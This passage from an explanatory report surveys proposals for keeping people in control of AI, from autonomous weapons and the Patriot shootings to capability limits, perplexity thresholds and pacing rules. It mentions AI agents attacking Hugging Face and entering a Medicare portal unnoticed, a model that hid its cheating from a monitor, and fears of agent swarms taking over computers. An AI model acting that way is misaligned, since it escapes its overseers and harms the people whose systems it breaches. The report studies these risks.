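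The directive resembles Green's proposal in requiring realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The public does not see most of that evidence, and the directive exempts some weapons, including certain human-supervised defences against incoming missiles.

### The Patriot shootings

The American Patriot system is a defence of that kind. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software classified the jet as an incoming missile of a type that attacks radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing Kevin Main and David Williams, who were aboard the Tornado.

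The crew had the authority to hold fire but little basis for refusing to fire. A British military inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications links it needed to check with other units. The crew's training had prepared them to react quickly but gave them little practice in spotting a false classification.

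On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The commander ordered the launchers readied, apparently without intending to fire yet. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

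An advisory panel to the Defense Department reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust its software. The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control. A rule that a person must approve each launch would not have saved the Tornado, because a person did approve that launch. The crew needed another source of information, or more time to look for one.

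### What governments have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A draft text by the chair of their expert group refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

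Under its mandate, the group was to meet in March and in late August and early September, then report in November 2026 to the treaty's review conference, which would consider what should follow. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and even if states decided to negotiate one, the process could take years. General rules still apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

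States that want to move faster could negotiate elsewhere. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, backed further work on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, but the United States and Russia voted against. A majority could write a treaty without them, as other states did with landmines, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out, which would probably include some of the biggest developers of these weapons.

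The United States and China have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that didn't define control or provide for inspections. It was still worth having, because neither country gains much from a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake.

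The Lima statement covers the decision but not the warnings on which a leader would base it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He could doubt the satellite report because he had other evidence to compare it with. If an AI system had combined the satellite and radar data into a single confident assessment, he might have had no reason to doubt it, yet humans would still have controlled the decision in the statement's sense.

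### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026, the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the bans in its terms on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence.

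The department held that the military has to obey the law, and that a private supplier should not decide how it operates within the law. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

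Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled how much human control a weapon needs.

The department has a reasonable argument about who should decide, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A contract also protects nobody if the military can buy from a competitor instead. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement, although it said its terms also kept people responsible for the use of force. But the department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time, and even the current version allows fully autonomous weapons once officials approve them. Until Congress or a treaty sets a firmer limit, a supplier's terms are one of the few restrictions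 the department can't change by itself.

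## Would building only limited kinds of AI keep people in control?

Anthropic's terms restricted how the Defense Department could use a model that already existed. Some proposals would set limits earlier, when developers decide what to build. If developers don't build systems too capable or independent for people to control, no one will have to rely on a tired overseer or a supplier's contract to restrain them. The proposals differ mainly over which abilities developers should leave out.

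### Humanist superintelligence

When Suleyman set out his idea of "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, he admitted that nobody he had met could say how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He proposes avoiding part of the problem by building systems that each specialise in one field, such as medicine or energy, and have limited freedom to act by themselves. Such a medical system might outperform every doctor at diagnosis without being able to run a company or improve its own software. Suleyman thinks these systems would be easier to contain and would still provide almost all the benefits of AI.

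He did not specify how narrow a system must be or how much autonomy is too much, so the best guide to what he meant is what his division at Microsoft has built since. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the launch as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to VentureBeat, the team's first three models were narrow ones that transcribed speech, generated speech and made images.

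Seven more models followed in June 2026. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, promised that Microsoft's systems "must remain tools", but the seven included a general reasoning model and a coding model designed to work as an agent. None was specifically for medicine or energy, though Microsoft announced that it would build a health model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals. In a speech the same day, Suleyman also offered businesses "custom agents that you will control" (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026).

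Microsoft's clearest limits are on how its models should behave. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) summarises a draft code of conduct that the company published in September. Under the draft, a model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. It may not set its own goals, give itself more access, hide its actions from human auditors or keep working after its authorisation expires. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model should fail at a task rather than break a rule to finish it. According to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a disastrous impact*, Suleyman wrote, "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control."

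A model that obeyed this code would not have broken into Hugging Face. But a model has to be trained to obey it, and Microsoft had not yet done that with any model when it published the draft. The company planned to revise the code by the end of the year and use it from 2027. It also asked the public how AI development can keep advancing within the necessary safety limits, although humanist superintelligence was supposed to answer roughly that question.

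The code also covers only Microsoft's own models. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* reports that the company has relied on OpenAI's technology for years, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft will keep its early access to OpenAI's best models. Microsoft could follow every rule in the code and still sell products that run on models the code doesn't cover.

### Tool AI

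Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would ban AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes autonomy as how independently a system acts, generality as the range of tasks it can handle, and intelligence as how well it does them. A system with at most two of these properties can be what he calls Tool AI, provided people can control it.

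| Example | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Aguirre's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No | Allowed |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| "Oracle" that answers hard questions but takes no action | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed with great care |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned |

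Real systems have each property to some degree, so regulators would argue about which systems had enough of all of them to be limited. Aguirre therefore proposes that governments limit the amount of computing used to train a model and the speed at which it runs, which are easier to measure. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips, so governments would need the cooperation of only a few firms.

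The chips themselves could enforce much of the limit. They could be designed to connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of the cluster. They could also stop working after a set amount of computation until they received a new licence, so a regulator could switch off a model by withholding the licence. Regulators could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

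Progress in software is the main threat to this plan. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that today needs ten times the permitted computing would fit under the cap in two and a half years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap while companies pressed them to raise it. Aguirre concedes that governments might eventually have to regulate by risk or capability instead, and then they would again have to argue about which systems are in the middle.

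Aguirre's proposal would keep chatbots, research tools and narrow systems that outperform people. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on Tool AI in *Keep the Future Human*, accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". Aguirre answers that almost everyone will still get the benefits if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, whereas a disaster could be permanent. This argument is strong for people who expect to be alive in thirty years, but much weaker for someone dying of cancer now.

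He is also less sure that people could manage the tools than his title suggests. He says "maybe", as long as the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Developers have since gone well past that level.

### Predictions without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, proposes building AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts things but doesn't try to bring anything about. One part would form theories that could account for the data and give each a probability. A second part would answer questions by weighing those theories.

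Suppose the infection-control doctor asked a Scientist AI about her 10,000 pages of records. It might estimate a 60% probability that the ventilation was to blame and a 30% probability that the catheters were, and it would have no stake in which she replaced. Its developers would train it to explain what people write instead of imitating them. If a manager had written that the ventilation was fine, its possible explanations would include both that this was true and that the manager wanted to avoid blame.

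Bengio and colleagues would also use a Scientist AI to check AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded a threshold. The threshold would have to be very low. If it were 1%, an agent could take a thousand actions that each had a 0.9% chance of causing serious harm, and about nine of them would cause it.

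In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The biggest gap in the proposal was that nobody had shown a system built this way could match the models companies already sell. A good predictor is also close to being a planner. If the doctor asks which of fifty measures would reduce infections most, the answer is a plan, and somebody could connect the system to software that carries it out.

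### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could become extremely capable without anyone building a single all-purpose agent. He called the alternative "comprehensive AI services". In a hospital, one service might read scans, another plan the rota and a third write letters to patients. Each would have a defined task, limited time and computing power, and no goals beyond that task. Even developing new AI could be divided among services, with one proposing designs and another testing them.

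This would keep nearly all the benefits, since the services together could do whatever a general agent could. Drexler meant it partly as a forecast, but companies instead trained a few general models and sold each one for thousands of different jobs. If the same model reads the scans, plans the rota and writes the letters, all three services share its faults. Even when each service does its own job correctly, a collection of them can also behave in ways that nobody chose. For example, the rota planner might cut staff on quiet wards while the admissions service sends more patients there because they have empty beds.

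Aguirre's proposal has the same problem. He would let people combine limited tools into a system that is general and highly capable as a whole, provided they can monitor and understand how its parts work together. The hospital would then have to oversee the connections between the tools as well as the tools themselves.

### The Superintelligence Statement

The Superintelligence Statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, as well as people with very different views, such as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. They want to keep AI tools, which they think could improve health and prosperity.

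The text is only a few sentences long, which probably helped it attract so many signatures, but it leaves out how a prohibition would work. Developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, so a government would need some way to tell beforehand whether a model would be superintelligent. It also doesn't define how much agreement counts as consensus. Researchers might struggle to agree on the safety of a system that nobody is allowed to build, though they could learn a good deal from weaker ones. A supporter could reply that the developer should have to prove the system is safe, as the maker of a new drug does.

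### Tools that become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that limits on autonomy would not last, because agents are worth more. If a job takes 100 steps and a model needs five seconds for each, an agent finishes in about eight minutes. When a person spends a minute approving each step, the same job takes 108 minutes. A company that sells the slower version will lose customers to a competitor selling the faster one.

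Branwen also thought agents would be more intelligent. A system that can decide what to look up, which experiment to run and when to keep thinking will learn more than one that waits for instructions. For example, a model that can run its own code and see it fail will usually write better code than one that can't.

Turning a tool into an agent takes little work. A short program can prompt a model for the next step, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. Programmers were doing this with GPT-4 within weeks of its release in 2023. Microsoft has promised that its systems will remain tools, but it now sells agents. It also lets developers adjust the inner workings of its models, which could weaken any restraint Microsoft has trained into them.

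Aguirre's reply is to make agents less profitable by imposing strict liability on systems that combine all three properties. Their developers would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. If an agent would bring in $1 million more than a tool but its developer expected to pay $2 million in damages, the tool would be the better business. This should work for ordinary accidents but works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and so has little reason to worry about losses beyond that point.

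Drexler could answer that a system can act on its own and still have a narrow task, a budget and a time limit. I think this is the better reply, because AI would not have to stay passive as long as an agent stopped when its job was done.

 

### What narrow systems would miss

General models have overtaken specialised ones at many tasks, so a rule favouring narrow systems might deprive people of large benefits. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, a Google model tuned for medicine. With careful prompting, but without being tuned for medicine, GPT-4 answered 90.2% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. In mathematics, Google DeepMind used systems specialised in proofs and geometry to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International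 Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold.

Even MAI-DxO, Suleyman's main example of a domain-specific system, runs on a general language model. The system is domain-specific only in the job it is given, and the underlying model could do many other things if someone asked it to.

Supporters of narrow systems can point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Specialising can also save money. Suleyman says a Microsoft model tuned for Excel matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and is up to ten times more efficient, though the efficiency figure is Microsoft's own projection, based partly on published prices. He also expects the Mayo Clinic model to outperform general systems, but he made that prediction before anyone had built it.

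The objection is weaker against the proposals from Aguirre and Bengio, which would both allow a system to cover every subject. They would remove its independence or its goals, and the doctor with the infection report needs neither. She would lose more if she wanted the system to do something like run a laboratory overnight, where the benefit comes from not having to wait for a person.

### The developer who refuses limits

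Suleyman concedes that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. A company that limits its own models could therefore lose its customers, and with them its influence over the industry. To address this, he wants companies and governments to coordinate. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’ Could Make* reports that he also supports regulation and a role for standards bodies. Yet he expects the computing used to train frontier models to grow a thousandfold in three years, and he has promised to increase Microsoft's own rapidly. Aguirre's cap is meant to prevent growth on that scale.

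Aguirre replies that nobody wins by being first to build something uncontrollable. He says a race between the United States and China would decide which country superintelligence takes over first. If both governments believed this, each would have a selfish reason to stop, and the controls on chips would let each check that the other had stopped.

But a rival can profit from ignoring the limits without building superintelligence. It can sell a slightly riskier agent this year, and so can the next company. Governments may also disagree about where the danger starts. Aguirre acknowledges little precedent for preventing a major power from developing a technology it strongly wants, so he thinks China and the United States would each have to decide against superintelligence for their own reasons. One company's voluntary limits are still useful to its customers, but they can't protect those customers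 from anyone else's agents.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think restricting development is mostly the wrong approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to rearrange their work around a new technology. That would give people time to adapt the controls they already use, such as audits, monitoring, tight permissions and automatic cut-offs. They also expect companies to avoid systems they can't control, because unreliable products are bad for business.

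Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. For example, email providers and banks can improve their defences against convincing fraudulent emails written with AI, whichever model the criminals used. Limits on development become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that such limits would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone.

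In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with researchers who expect much faster progress, they later accepted that AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, which matters because an institution such as a hospital can adapt to a new kind of software in ten years but probably not in ten weeks.

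The incidents of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. Hugging Face contained the attack by OpenAI's agents with ordinary security work. But commercial self-interest did not make OpenAI stop its tests at the first warning, and Services Australia never noticed the agent in its Medicare portal. If resilience is to replace limits on what companies build, organisations like Services Australia will need better security before another agent reaches them.

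## Would slowing AI development keep people in control?

Services Australia can probably make its portal secure, but the work will take months, and AI companies will keep training more capable agents in the meantime. The case for slowing down is that people need time to find out how a model fails and to build defences against it, and they lose control if new abilities arrive faster than they can do that.

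Suppose a company's testers need 60 days to learn how a new model misbehaves. If the company trains a better model every six months, its staff spend about four of those months using a model they understand. If AI speeds up the research so that a better model arrives every six weeks, the company will always be relying on a model it hasn't finished testing, even if everyone is as careful as before. Supporters of "pacing" would hold back the next model until the testers have caught up.

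### From open letters to company policy

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling dangerous agents. He compares studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

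Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment.

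Companies had already begun to hold back some work. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary critical of the company. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and says the pause put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed almost immediately that "we need to pace the frontier".

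Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement in which about 1,337 people, including senior staff at the major Western AI companies, ask the US government to help them pace progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate as a way to oversee AI, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

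### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement on how people can keep control of the future. OpenAI wants limits on how far superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer would also have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

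OpenAI gives an unusual reason for the first limit. It argues that a system vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. If the doctor in charge of infection control had such a system, it might recommend rebuilding the hospital's water supply for reasons she couldn't follow in a lifetime of study. She could refuse, but she would have no grounds to, and refusing would probably lead to deaths. After a year of approving such recommendations, she would be in much the same position as the nurse who confirms two hundred rankings a shift without reading them. The system would meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition because it would respond to the right reasons, but it would fail their tracing condition because nobody would understand what it could do.

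Some people would accept that bargain if patients lived longer. But the doctor couldn't tell a perfectly aligned system from a slightly misaligned one, and the difference might matter enormously. A limit on capability would keep the system at a level where she and her colleagues could still find out which it was.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. That is a sensible place to start, but developers could easily make the test unreliable. A model trained like the one in Baker and colleagues' experiment, which learned to leave its cheating out of its written reasoning, might look easy to monitor. Testers would need to include cases where they already knew the model had misbehaved, and count how many the monitor caught.

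### Perplexity as a yardstick

Setting thresholds requires a scale for comparing models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and OpenAI's statement then adopted it. Pachocki wants developers to compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of data.

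Suppose a model reads N tokens and, before seeing each one, gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity ℓ and its perplexity are

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\ell}$$

Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

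OpenAI calculated its scores on a fixed sample of company code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores and abilities below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The probabilities follow from the formula, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability that appeared |
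|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

These small differences compound over a passage. When log-perplexity falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the model gives a typical 100-token stretch of code about ten billion times the probability it did before.

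Perplexity is an attractive measure because nobody has to guess in advance which abilities to test for. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit at 0.70 would make developers stop and examine their models before entering that range. Pachocki also thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

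Pachocki admits four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes in full. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that score, a small improvement could bring a large gain in ability, so evenly spaced thresholds would become more dangerous to cross.

He also admits that perplexity misses anything a model gains after pretraining, including the ability to reason at length before answering. This is the most damaging admission for a limit based on perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. If governments had set a limit just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those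 years might have gone ahead anyway. MAI-DxO, which gets better diagnoses out of an existing model, is a smaller example of a gain that perplexity misses.

Companies could fix part of the comparison problem by reporting a score per character instead of per token. If one company cuts text into tokens twice as long as another's, its score per token will be about twice as high for an equally good model. Differences in training data are harder to correct, because a company that trained on code resembling the test sample would score well without having a more capable model.

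A better score doesn't always mean more right answers either. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove mathematically that perplexity can be a poor way to choose between models. Suppose one model always favours the right token but gives it a probability of only 51%. Its log-perplexity is 0.67. Another model gives the right token a probability of 99% nine times out of ten, but only 30% the tenth time, when it favours a wrong one. Its log-perplexity is 0.13, a much better score, even though it makes more mistakes.

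Perplexity also can't show how far a model exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small models, which were far less intelligent than people in most other ways. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and would have to rely heavily on those tests. Pachocki has not yet proposed a figure or date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Publishing the scores is still useful, because outsiders can now see that OpenAI's pretraining has begun to improve quickly again.

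### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published a few hours before OpenAI's statement, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks companies can build it safely. Instead, he wants American law to slow the companies at or near the frontier, and sets out five principles for doing so.

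Under the first two, companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a rule limited to commercial releases would have missed them.

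The third principle would place independent evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Banking regulators similarly station supervisors in large banks. The fifth principle would stop companies from training or deploying models above a given level of capability unless their safeguards had kept up. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power and would let a government agency set the exact thresholds.

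The fourth principle deals with recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI to build more capable AI, which then helps build its successor. Amodei wants to prevent the full version, in which people no longer take part. He would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. He compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

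Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The company has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, beyond the dozens already moved. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

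### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei hoped for a delay of a year or two. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested his waiting period in a computer model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, about a third of a year, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

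The effect is small because research continues during the wait. Suppose a company finishes a better model every four months. Under a 60-day rule, its researchers spend about half their time with the second-best model instead of the best, but the second-best model is only four months older. The total delay grows beyond 60 days because the rule applies to every new model and each delay slows work on the next.

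These figures depend on a forecast in which AI soon does most AI research. If people still limit the pace of research, a company loses less by waiting, and the rule would delay progress by even less. The estimate doesn't cover Amodei's whole plan, because an agency could also extend the wait and his fifth principle could stop an unsafe model altogether.

Even a short wait also lets people study a model before it influences its successor. Two weeks may be enough to run a standard set of tests. That is probably too little time to discover rare misbehaviour, given that OpenAI took about eight weeks to find out that its agent had breached the Medicare portal.

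### Who decides, and who checks

Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals would both make developers prove their safeguards at each new level of capability. But Amodei would let a company continue as long as its safeguards kept up, while OpenAI would limit superintelligence even if it were aligned. The proposals also differ on enforcement.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had already signed a third set of terms, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

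| Question | OpenAI's statement | Amodei's principles | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | Developers agree common standards, and "society" decides how far AI may exceed people | Congress, with details left to an agency | The companies work on shared standards, with no fixed capability limit |
| Who checks? | It doesn't say | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside each company | An outside auditor |
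| What happens on breach? | It doesn't say | Authorities can block training, internal use or release, and companies remain liable for harm | No legal penalty |

OpenAI does have proposals for government in a blueprint for federal regulation that it published in June, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. But in its November statement, OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. A common standard solves that problem only if somebody can check whether companies follow it.

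Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw Anthropic's original November schedule or can confirm when training starts. However, Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the company probably did delay the work. The 14-day rule is harder to verify because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as exempt safety work. One experiment can easily serve both safety and capability. Studying why a model makes mistakes, for example, may show its developers how to improve both.

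Embedded evaluators are supposed to settle such questions. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has announced it will allow them in some form. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see which experiments are running can't tell whether a company is keeping to the wait.

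Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight also apply to evaluators. Full access would give evaluators the knowledge they need, but they would lack causal power if they could only write a report. Ofqual's advisory group was in that position when the regulator standardised school grades. Amodei's plan would at least let the authorities act on the evaluators' findings by blocking a model.

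### Rivals who don't slow down

If one company waits six weeks and its competitors don't, people gain little control over AI as a whole, because the most capable model in the world may still arrive on the same day. The company that waits does gain some control over its own system. For example, OpenAI's agents can't break into anyone's network while OpenAI has stopped running them.

Parekh reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was among the executives who supported Amodei's first essay within hours. Google then released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This doesn't prove that Google skipped safety work. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, and Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting progress. But customers who need the best available model have little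 reason to wait for a company that slows down.

Amodei argues that careful companies can lead others to follow their example by attracting better staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". He concedes that this works best for the leading company. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose the position that gives it influence if it repeatedly delayed by six weeks. He therefore has good reason to want a law that binds every American company equally.

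An American law wouldn't bind China. Amodei says America's lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that. He says a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a delay that long would use up the whole lead. He wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which could lengthen the lead, and supports the incident hotline the two governments have set up.

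Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States can't get that much time without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without falling behind.

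The two men mainly disagree about how hard alignment is. If a year of work would solve most of the problem, Amodei's approach could be enough. If it would take ten, his plan would use up much of America's lead and still leave people unable to control what came next. Neither can prove his estimate. Lifland's plan prepares for the worse case, but a pause would give away some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

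### Advantage to the companies already ahead

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, after raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei asked for new laws 11 days later. Critics suspect the company wants rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that regulating only companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules. He also asks who would oversee the regulator. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

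A $50 million audit would be a minor expense for Anthropic but would ruin most start-ups. Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, though, where a company already has to spend enormous sums on computing. The companies most at risk would be those just below the threshold, which might stay there to avoid the cost.

The waiting period helps the leading companies less than an audit would. It makes a company do without its best model, which hurts most if that model already does much of the company's research. A smaller competitor whose staff still do most of the work themselves would lose less.

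Amodei also wants to keep the ordinary rules of liability, so obeying the new law wouldn't protect a negligent company from lawsuits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as his own proposals. His November essay calls for federal rules that are mainly a minimum states can exceed. A company looking for protection from competitors and courts would be unlikely to ask for these rules. But UA.News reports that a bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the part about overriding state law. Congress should judge Anthropic by the bill it lobbies for as well as by its chief executive's essays.

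### What delay costs

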